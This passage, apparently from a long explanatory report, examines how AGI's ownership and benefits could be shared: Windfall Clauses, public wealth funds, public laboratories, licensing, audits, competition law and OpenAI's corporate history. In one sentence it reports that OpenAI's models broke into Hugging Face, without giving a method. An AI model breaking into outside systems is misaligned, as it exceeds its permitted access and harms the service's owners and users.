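| Splits the profit equally among four companies, each bound separately | $500 billion each | $16 billion |
| Does either, under a clause that adds up the whole group's profits | $2 trillion | $209 billion |

Careful drafting deals with this fairly well. The clause should bind the parent company and count the profits of every company in the group, wherever they arise.

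Selling the technology to an outsider is harder to prevent. If the company sold a finished AGI at a fair price, the proceeds would count as profit under the clause. But it might sell early, when the technology looked promising and its value was still uncertain. A price of $90 billion would fall below the first threshold in the example, and the buyer, who would not be bound by the clause, could go on to earn trillions. Founders who owned part of the buyer would share in those earnings.

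The value of such a contract would depend partly on the remedies available in court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that a judge would probably not undo a sale to a buyer who had acted in good faith.

The charity or other counterparty could then claim only damages, and English courts ignore losses they regard as "remote speculation". A judge might put profits from AGI in that category until the company earned them.

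Damages are also a weak deterrent. English courts strike out penalties that are out of all proportion to the injured party's interests, so a company that broke the clause would risk paying roughly what it already owed, plus legal costs. In the condition *p × F ≥ G*, the penalty *F* is then about equal to the gain *G*, and the promise holds only if enforcement is nearly certain. With a 60% chance of enforcement, a company that owed $209 billion would pay about $125 billion on average after a breach, saving about $84 billion.

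*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* recommends several fixes. Experts chosen in advance could value the lost profits, although the company would push for experts who doubted that AGI was near. The other party should give something in return, because English courts won't order a company to carry out a promise that was purely a gift. The most promising fix is to pledge a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that nobody can buy elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation's stake avoids much of the problem because the Foundation already owns its shares.

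Timing may be an even bigger obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they estimated the expected cost of signing at about $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argued that directors could lawfully agree to this because American courts judge a decision by its expected cost when it was made.

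If the chance were 20% and the profits started in ten years, the same method would give an expected cost of about $340 billion, more than 500 times as much. Directors would find that much harder to justify to shareholders. No frontier developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, and those most likely to owe money under one now have the strongest reasons to refuse.

### Public wealth funds and government stakes

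A public wealth fund would take its share earlier, by owning stock. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that if machines create more of the wealth and workers less, most of it will go to those who "own the robots", so more people need to own them.

OpenAI proposed such a fund on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in the growth that AI produces. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

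In June, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reported that officials had discussed whether AI companies might voluntarily hand over shares, whose returns might pay for a dividend to American households. Altman had first raised the idea with President Trump in 2025. In July, Financial Express' *Why does OpenAI want the US government to own a 5% stake* described a proposal for each leading American developer to give 5% of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1% to 5% and said that the plan would need no taxpayers' money. It was not known whether the other developers would agree, and Thubron reported that Anthropic was not involved in the talks.

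At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, 5% of the company would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each person would receive about $9 a year. The stake would become significant only if OpenAI grew enormously. At the 10% yearly dilution assumed earlier for the Foundation, it would also shrink to about 3% of the company in five years.

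Whether a fixed stake or a Windfall Clause would yield more depends on how much the company earns. If it earned $1 trillion a year, a fund that owned 5% of the company would have a claim on $50 billion of those earnings, while the clause would yield $9 billion. At $5 trillion, the fund's claim would be $250 billion and the clause would yield $809 billion. But the fund would receive cash only when the company paid dividends or the fund sold shares.

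The American government has some recent experience as a shareholder. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals involving shares or rights to shares, worth around $30 billion. The largest in chips was an $8.9 billion investment in Intel. That stake's value peaked at $61 billion and later fell to about $41 billion, still more than four times the amount invested. But analysts told Mint that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority, and one complained that the portfolio had many dealmakers and "no chief investment officer".

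Critics worry most about a government that both regulates a company and profits from it. If regulators delayed a model and OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, the fund would lose $6.25 billion. That is small compared with the federal budget, but politicians might hesitate to cut a dividend that every household receives. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that the companies may want insurance against regulation, among other things. A company that gave away 5% of its shares to avoid a rule that would have cost it 10% of its value would lose half as much.

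A government could reduce the conflict by giving the fund independent managers, separating them from the regulators and setting the dividend by formula. It could also take non-voting shares, since Americans would receive the money either way. The government's Intel stake came without board seats, and even with votes, 5% of OpenAI's ordinary stock would bring little control while the Foundation appoints the directors.

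The fund is more credible than a promise to donate profits, because OpenAI could not take back shares it had already transferred. The public's claim on the fund would be less secure. Alaska's constitution protects its fund's capital but not the dividend. The governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. An American fund would also leave out about 96% of humanity, although OpenAI said in its June plan that the transformation should belong to "everyone".

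### Putting governments in charge

A public claim on profits leaves the company's managers in charge. People who think no private group should control AGI have proposed public laboratories, which could take at least three forms.

| | Nationalised laboratory | International laboratory | Public model alongside private ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leadership | One national government | Member governments, through a council | Public universities or agencies |
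| Who pays | That country's taxpayers | Taxpayers in the member states | Taxpayers, usually in much smaller sums |
| Who gets access | Whoever the government allows | Whoever the members agree to admit | Anyone, if the laboratory publishes the weights |
| What restrains a government | Its own courts, legislature and voters | The votes of other members | Private rivals, and copies it cannot recall |

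Nationalisation is appealing because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders. A public laboratory could also delay a dangerous model without regard to a share price, and any profits would go to the treasury. But the American constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost more than $2.3 trillion at their recent valuations, nearly half of what the federal government collects in a year.

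The main objection to nationalisation is that it could concentrate too much power in the government. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. Voters can't punish a government for decisions they know nothing about. AGI could also automate much of the work of policing, propaganda, intelligence and war, so a president might need the cooperation of far fewer people to abuse it. When a private company runs the laboratory under government supervision, each can refuse to go along with the other, but nationalisation removes the company's ability to refuse.

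The value of the company's refusal is debatable. The American government can already order companies to give its contracts priority and can restrict what they sell. Financial Express reported that in June 2026, Anthropic temporarily suspended access to its latest models after the government told it to keep certain foreign nationals from using them. So private ownership didn't prevent the government from deciding who could use the technology, though Anthropic's managers remained free to object in public and in court.

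An international laboratory would prevent any single government from making the final decisions alone. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Each member state has one vote on the council that appoints the director-general, and contributes roughly in proportion to its national income. Another is Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which a country's votes depended largely on how much it invested in the system and used it.

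Many governments might find a shared laboratory more legitimate than AGI Corp, an American company, even if they could buy its shares. They would also have a financial reason to prefer the laboratory, because the United States would normally tax AGI Corp's profits first. Bostrom concedes both points and allows that China might be more willing to close its own projects for a shared laboratory than for an American company.

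He doubts that it would work in practice. CERN publishes its science, but an AGI laboratory would have to protect its models from theft while employing people from dozens of countries. It would also have to keep up with private companies, and OpenAI's cash shortfall for 2026 alone is about 30 times CERN's annual budget of roughly $1.5 billion. Unless governments agreed by treaty to ban other frontier projects, the laboratory would be one more competitor. Such a treaty would probably do more to control AGI than the laboratory would, but governments show little sign of being ready to sign one.

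### Public models that compete with private ones

A government can avoid most of these difficulties by building a public model and leaving the private ones alone. It doesn't need to buy out any company or wait for a treaty. Like an open-weight model, a good enough public model would let customers stop relying on a private company, and its makers would have no commercial reason to hide how they trained it.

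Switzerland has one of the most complete examples of a publicly funded model. Its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights and training code and documented the training data, far more than most developers of open-weight models disclose. They trained it on up to 4,096 of the more than 10,000 chips in Alps, a public supercomputer. The research programme behind the model had roughly 20 million Swiss francs of public funding in addition to its computing time on Alps.

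Apertus meets the tests of access and openness better than anything from the frontier companies, but it is not as capable as their best models. Its larger version has less than a tenth as many parameters as Meta's Muse Spark Open. A hospital could use it for routine translation, but not as a substitute for AGI.

Other public programmes have more computing power. Jupiter, a supercomputer opened at Jülich in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 chips of the same type. Its €500 million budget covers construction and six years of operation. Every five days, OpenAI spends about that much more than it takes in. Scientists in many fields share Jupiter, so an AI laboratory could not have it to itself. The European Commission has also announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. A public laboratory with a whole gigafactory might get close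 to the frontier, but the Commission intends to build them with private companies, which will want much of the computing power for themselves.

A government could still misuse a public model, for example by training it to flatter the ruling party. Published data and code would help outsiders catch this, and users could switch to a private competitor. Budget cuts are the more likely danger. A parliament could end the programme in any year, and the public would have no more right to the next model than it has to Meta's. A public laboratory that reached AGI would also have to decide, as a private one would, whether publishing the weights was safe.

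The proposals that could start soonest would mostly share money without changing who has control. The table compares all the proposals against the five meanings of ownership.

| Form | Dispersed cash-flow rights | Dispersed control rights | Open access | Shared benefits | Several rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment, one company | Yes, among people with capital | Only if voting shares are widely held | Not required | Through taxes and charities' shares | No |
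| Open global investment, several companies | Yes, among people with capital | Only if voting shares are widely held | Not required | Through taxes, charities' shares and lower prices | Yes |
| Windfall Clause | No | No | No | Yes, above the threshold and if courts enforce it | No effect |
| Public wealth fund with 5% stakes | Slightly, through the fund | No | No | Yes, for one country's citizens | No effect |
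| Nationalised laboratory | No, the state holds them | No, one government decides | If the government allows it | If the government chooses | Possibly only abroad |
| International laboratory | Among member states, if it earns profits | Among member governments | If the members agree | If the members agree | Yes, unless a treaty bans them |
| Public model alongside private ones | No | Only over the public model | Yes, if the weights are public | Yes, through free use | Yes, if it can reach the frontier |

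## The case for law instead of promises

A company owes nothing under a Windfall Clause until it signs one, and OpenAI's plan for a public stake depends on OpenAI handing over the shares. A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it. People who prefer law to pledges argue that a company's statement of purpose is no evidence of how it will act once pursuing that purpose becomes expensive, so its duties have to come from outside the company.

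Sen. Bernie Sanders's office bases its case for law on AI companies' safety promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or delay development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and the office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to act on this. That claim is too strong, since OpenAI says it has slowed or stopped work on safety grounds, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

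### Whether the pledge is only rhetoric

Some scholars go further and argue that talk of AGI for humanity makes the companies' own authority look natural. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He examined what their wording assumes and leaves out, and found four rhetorical moves in each.

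- The author disowns the role of prophet and then plays it. Amodei criticised AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicted that AI could double the human lifespan.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history, with little sign of the investors and executives who chose to build it. Altman sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked".
- The author admits a risk, then carries on as if it made no difference. Altman gives job losses one paragraph.
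- The company seems indispensable, although neither author discusses its competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett concludes that two rivals with such different leaders would probably not write so similarly by choice alone, and that the similarity comes at least partly from the position both companies occupy. The essays never mention other ways of governing AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) adds in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about a distant future are nearly impossible to check now, and that they cast private companies as the technology's rightful stewards.

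Two essays are weak evidence for a claim about institutions. Barkett had no comparison company, and he acknowledges that he did not study whether readers were persuaded. A later OpenAI publication also fits his pattern poorly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that democratically accountable standards should replace this arrangement.

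Even if Barkett is right, his argument does not show that the pledge is false. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would make the pledge, hearing it should raise the observer's confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to about 51%. The pledge remains unproven, however often it is repeated. Barkett himself says he is not arguing that Altman and Amodei are wrong. He wants institutions in which companies must present their interests as interests, and a hearing for a government licence would be one.

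### A licence to train or deploy

Under a licensing system, a developer may not act until the government says yes. It would work roughly like this:

1. The law sets a threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training or a dangerous capability.
2. A developer that wants to train a model above the threshold applies first, and explains how it will test the model and keep it secure.
3. The regulator refuses, or grants the licence with conditions.
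4. The developer applies again before it releases the finished model.
5. Inspectors check that the developer is meeting the conditions, and the regulator can suspend or revoke the licence if it isn't.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that contains most of this. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would authorise the development of advanced models and approve them before deployment. It could also order a dangerous model disconnected or disabled. Companies could lose their authorisation, and executives who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that laboratories would have to open all their digital and physical infrastructure to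 the department, whose head could move the threshold as the technology advanced. The bill is still in committee.

The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, which matters more to the pledge than the licence does. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. That is close to what most companies mean by AGI. No single company would own AGI under this bill, because no company could lawfully build it, but nobody would receive its benefits either.

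A legislature willing to permit AGI could use licence conditions to enforce the pledge. Investors already need regulators' approval to take control of an American bank. An AI licence could similarly cap the votes one person may hold, require approval for a sale, or oblige the company to serve its competitors. It could therefore cover ownership, control, access and safety together, which none of the other three instruments can do. The conditions reported for the Sanders and Casar bill concern safety and inspection.

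Losing a licence would also cost a company far more than any likely fine. If revocation would wipe out a company worth $1.25 trillion, a 4% chance of it would offset a $50 billion gain from breaking the pledge. But a regulator would hesitate to close a company if hospitals and banks relied on its models, and the company would know this. The regulator could more believably threaten to refuse permission to train the next model while letting the existing ones keep running.

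Lawmakers would also have to choose between licensing models and licensing companies. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Position* (2026) that rules attached to a model weaken as more of its ability comes from extra computation when it runs, software built around it, or access to restricted data. In one case they cite, a new technique let a small open model perform about as well as larger reasoning models. They propose keeping the rules on models and adding rules on the organisations behind them. A company licence would also suit the pledge better, because the pledge is about companies.

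A milder alternative to licensing would let companies release models unless the government blocks them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models. With a blocking power, a company can release its model if an overworked agency fails to act, whereas under a licensing system the model would stay in the laboratory.

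### Independent audits

Audits help outsiders see what a company is doing. The law specifies what the auditor must examine, such as whether the company followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The company gives the auditor access to its models, test results, records and staff. The auditor reports to a regulator, who can demand changes or impose a fine. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, as companies generally do for financial audits, it can look for a lenient one.

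California has started with rules for AI auditors. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) reported that one new law, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent assessors, and another, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, with rules on independence and record-keeping. But SB 813 does not itself require any developer to commission an audit.

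Audits can also fall behind the technology. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for mandatory audits, said that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

Audits alone can't enforce the pledge, because somebody still has to act on what the auditor finds. A safety auditor also has no reason to ask who benefits from a model. A legislature could widen the audit to cover how far a company's best internal model is ahead of anything it sells, how long the company has kept that model to itself, and who gets early access. This would help address the risk that a company uses AGI privately for months before anyone else knows it exists.

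### Duties to serve everyone

Legislatures have long accepted that one company may own the only power lines in a town, and have regulated how it treats its customers. The law designates the company as a utility and requires it to serve anyone who pays. The company must publish its prices and charge similar customers the same. A commission then limits its total revenue with a formula:

*R = C + r × B*

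*C* is the company's yearly costs, including depreciation and taxes, *B* is the capital it has invested, and *r* is the return the commission allows on that capital. An AI developer with yearly costs of $60 billion, invested capital of $200 billion and an allowed return of 10% could collect $80 billion a year. If it could otherwise have charged $150 billion for the same service, its customers would save $70 billion.

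The owners would keep their shares and votes but lose most of the monopoly profit. Altman and Pachocki's comparison of AI with rural electricity supports this duty fairly well, although they did not call for it. None of the AI laws described below imposes it.

Applying utility regulation to AI would be awkward. When a company's permitted profit rises with its investment, it has a reason to build data centres it doesn't need. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive to overinvest in 1962. A duty to serve everyone also conflicts with the need to refuse a customer who wants help attacking a hospital. Utilities may refuse customers on published grounds that apply to everyone, but an AI developer with the same right could still call a competitor unsafe when it was merely inconvenient. And because the duty covers only what the company sells, a developer could treat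 every customer equally while keeping its best model for its own research.

### Competition law

American competition law already applies to AI companies, but it doesn't prohibit a single company from owning AGI, which is what the pledge renounces. To win a monopolisation case, the government must define a market and show that the company has monopoly power in it and gained or kept that power by improperly excluding competitors. A company that reached AGI first because its research was better wouldn't have broken the law, though it might have if it had also signed exclusive contracts for most of the world's advanced chips.

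If the government wins a competition case, a judge can order the company to stop the conduct, share data with competitors or sell part of the business, so competition law can occasionally change ownership. But it is slow for an industry where developers measure their leads in months. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 but did not decide on remedies until September 2025, nearly five years after the suit was filed. He ordered Google to share some search data but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

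Merger review is quicker because it usually happens before a deal closes, and it could stop a leading developer from buying its last serious rival.

Competition law can also hinder safety. Lehane wants laboratories to develop common standards and wants shared rules on when development should slow or stop. A private agreement between rivals to delay their products could look much like a cartel, so lawmakers who want both vigorous competition and coordinated pauses may have to write an exemption.

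### What the law already requires

Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI by early December 2026, and AP found no clear consensus on what such a law should contain. The binding rules come from the European Union and a few American states.

The EU has the broadest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and give technical information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, fine developers, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion. A fine of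 that size would not deter the company from taking a $50 billion gain, but losing the European market might.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028.

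| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Commission able to enforce since August 2026 | Safety, and slightly access, through information for companies that build on the models |
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety, and slightly access, through planning for a public computing cluster |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted, with the auditor register due by 2029 | Safety |
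| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Safety |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Safety |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Safety, without legal force |

None of these measures changes who owns a developer or who chooses its directors. A company that complied with all of them could still keep AGI to itself.

Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump. It consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The audits may resemble those that Illinois law will require, but a developer can break its promises under the accord without breaking the law. The accord could still be useful if Congress later tried to write it into law, since the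 signatories would find it awkward to oppose measures they had already accepted.

The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also deal mainly with safety. It would require audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced in July, it would also have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed to let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues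 (2026).

Even the July version would have left generally applicable state law in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). State supervision of OpenAI's charity would therefore probably survive either version.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

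### What OpenAI has asked for

Altman once asked for licensing, the strongest of these instruments. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away. He also recommended safety standards and independent audits.

OpenAI was less supportive of regulation when it faced an actual bill. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. The governor later vetoed the bill. Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the leading AI companies had moved from begging for regulation to promoting the policies they needed to grow and to beat China. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before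 a release would be "disastrous".

In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. It also proposed that Congress require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, and that federal law override state laws on the same risks. It did not propose requiring developers to have a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for the federal system and found that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

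Lehane went further on 9 September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He called for mandatory national rules, endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of them before. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that the company had lobbied against some of them. OpenAI then backed a federal requirement for outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

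The critic jeanne-s argues on a personal site that OpenAI has always claimed to want regulation while working to prevent it. The record from 2023 to 2025 fits this fairly well, but the 2026 record is harder to judge. Lehane attributes the change to a recent jump in capabilities, which is a sensible reason to change one's mind. But California's legislature had already passed all four bills when he formally endorsed them, so OpenAI risked little by endorsing them. Supporting a licence that a regulator could revoke would be much better evidence that its position has changed, and OpenAI has not returned to that idea. Lehane says public rules should reduce the concentration of power, but he proposes to do this through standards, verification and transparency, none of which would change who owns or controls OpenAI.

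### Incumbents, expertise and capture

Critics close to the White House argue that big developers want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV. A fixed compliance cost would indeed burden smaller companies more. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion, but 20% at a start-up earning $100 million. A licensing requirement could put smaller companies at an even greater disadvantage, because established companies would have the lawyers, track record and contacts to get licences first.

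Supporters of regulation reply that the rules can exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Lehane wants to confine the duties to a handful of laboratories. These limits would protect most start-ups, but a challenger to the leading companies, the kind of start-up that matters most to the pledge, would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor. Public funding for its first audits, or a firm deadline for deciding its licence application, would help.

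Open-weight models are harder to fit into a licensing system. Because nobody can recall them once they are released, a cautious regulator might refuse to license any, even fairly harmless ones, and so remove some of the big developers' competition.

Regulators may also know too little to do the job. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that CAISI's evaluations would have real force only if the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. AI companies can also hire away the regulator's best engineers. A levy on developers could pay for better salaries, and evaluators working inside the companies could narrow the gap in knowledge. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which helps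 a regulator that knows less than the company it supervises.

Even an expert regulator may be captured and come to see the industry's interests as its own. Having several enforcers makes this less likely, which is one reason to let stronger state laws stand. The usual counterargument is the cost of complying with many different rules. At the event covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the trade-group leader Matt Schruers said this cost falls especially heavily on smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a federal proposal that would override state laws for three years, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

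The government could abuse its power too. An official who can define "advanced" AI and withhold permission to build it could punish a company for criticising the president. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, worries that even voluntary testing could become a licensing system if the government classified the process. He prefers mostly open testing by CAISI, a civilian agency. Written criteria, published reasons and quick court appeals would limit the abuse of a formal licence, but a company under informal pressure has no decision to appeal.

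## Whether a mission structure survives the need for capital

No law in force decides who owns or directs a frontier developer, so the pledge depends for now on structures the companies wrote for themselves. Defenders say such a structure can survive outside investment. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified in May 2026 that broad investment "significantly derisks our ability to achieve our mission", according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Critics say the structure lasts only until the next funding round, because investors can demand changes before they pay. When OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.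 He saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

OpenAI has the longest record for testing these views. Many of its internal documents became public as exhibits in Musk's lawsuit, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes them one by one.

### From donations to a for-profit plan

In June 2015 Altman proposed an AI laboratory to Musk. A foundation would own its technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide the unclear cases. OpenAI's founding articles, filed that December, ruled out "the private gain of any person". Donors received nothing they could sell. OpenAI has never had a stricter structure, but in 2016 it was small, with 52 employees and about $13 million in revenue.

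In December 2016 Musk wrote that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because Google's DeepMind was moving faster. By August 2017 his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever hoped to raise far more than $100 million, because they feared the data centre alone would cost that much.

The founders were by then planning a for-profit company, and they fell out over who would control it. Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk 51.2% of the equity and themselves and Altman 11% each. Sutskever suggested a board with three seats for Musk and one for each of the other founders, but Musk wanted to appoint four directors. The fourth seat would have given him a majority instead of a possible tie, although he said his control would end quickly as the board grew to 12 or more.

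Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He said he didn't want such control, but they feared he would choose to keep it once the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". Kydland and Prescott made a similar argument about policymakers, who may announce a plan sincerely and later have reason to abandon it. Musk ended the talks and stopped his funding until the others committed to stay with the nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018.

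The founders' own estimate of their costs led them to consider leaving the charitable form before any outside investor had asked for anything. But two of them refused terms they thought dangerous, even though refusing risked the support of a donor who gave $38 million in all. Costs kept growing, and in December 2018 Musk told Altman that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

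### The capped-profit company

To raise capital, OpenAI created a company in which investors and employees could make a profit up to a limit. OpenAI (2019) said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years and that no existing legal form struck the right balance. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return as much as $1 billion. The nonprofit would own any returns above the limits, and its board would control the company.

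The other protections were strong. A term sheet from August 2018 advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that the company might never make a profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at a time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. That rule was clearer than anything OpenAI has published about its directors' conflicts of interest since the restructuring.

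A limit on private gain had replaced the ban. Musk accepted the principle in court, saying he was not opposed to a for-profit arm that served the nonprofit and capped investors' profits, according to Michigan Public (2026). Asked again, he replied that "it depends on how high the cap is", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). That is a fair answer, because a cap of 100 times the investment restricts investors only if the company becomes enormously valuable.

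OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower profit caps, and they seem to have done so. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* cites Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was "single digits now". But OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, and no public rule fixed the total investors could take. OpenAI also reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

### What Microsoft bought

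Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and about $13 billion by early 2023. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman said at the time that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, and Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Altman replied in a private message that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that he thought Microsoft was the way to get them "with the least compromise".

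Microsoft set a target return of $92 billion on its OpenAI investment in planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg's trial report, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times what it invested, far below the 100 times that some accounts have given. But the target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Musk's lawyer pointed out that it would more than double in less than four years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, retorted that the lawyer should also write down "zero" or "negative", since Microsoft could have lost everything.

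Nadella's reply justifies a high return for an early investor, but it does not explain why the cap on that return should keep rising. Under a fixed cap, all further gains eventually go to the charity. If the cap grows by 20% a year, the charity has to wait until the company outgrows the cap, and few companies grow that fast for long.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used their strongest power and dismissed Altman without a vote by investors, citing among other things a "consistent pattern of lying". The structure passed its hardest test of formal authority, but control depends on more than who can appoint and dismiss whom.

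By the next day Nadella had lawyers preparing the paperwork for a new company. He offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its models, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. Helen Toner, a director who had voted for the dismissal, testified that the offer "changed the calculus", because it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible.

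Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman returned after five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some proposed replacements and approved others, while Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically made the appointments. The two accounts are compatible, because Microsoft had no right to choose the charity's directors, but the board could hardly ignore a company that might soon employ its whole staff.

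Capital was not the only cause. The directors explained themselves badly, even to OpenAI's largest investor, and Nadella called the episode "amateur city". Many employees were loyal to Altman. They also had money at stake, because the company was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

Still, the directors failed to enforce a decision that they had the legal right to make. The OpenAI Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors could fail in the same way. Microsoft has less leverage than it did then, because OpenAI may now offer its products through any cloud provider, but that also gives a future OpenAI team more places to go if it falls out with the Foundation.

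### The attempt to remove the charity

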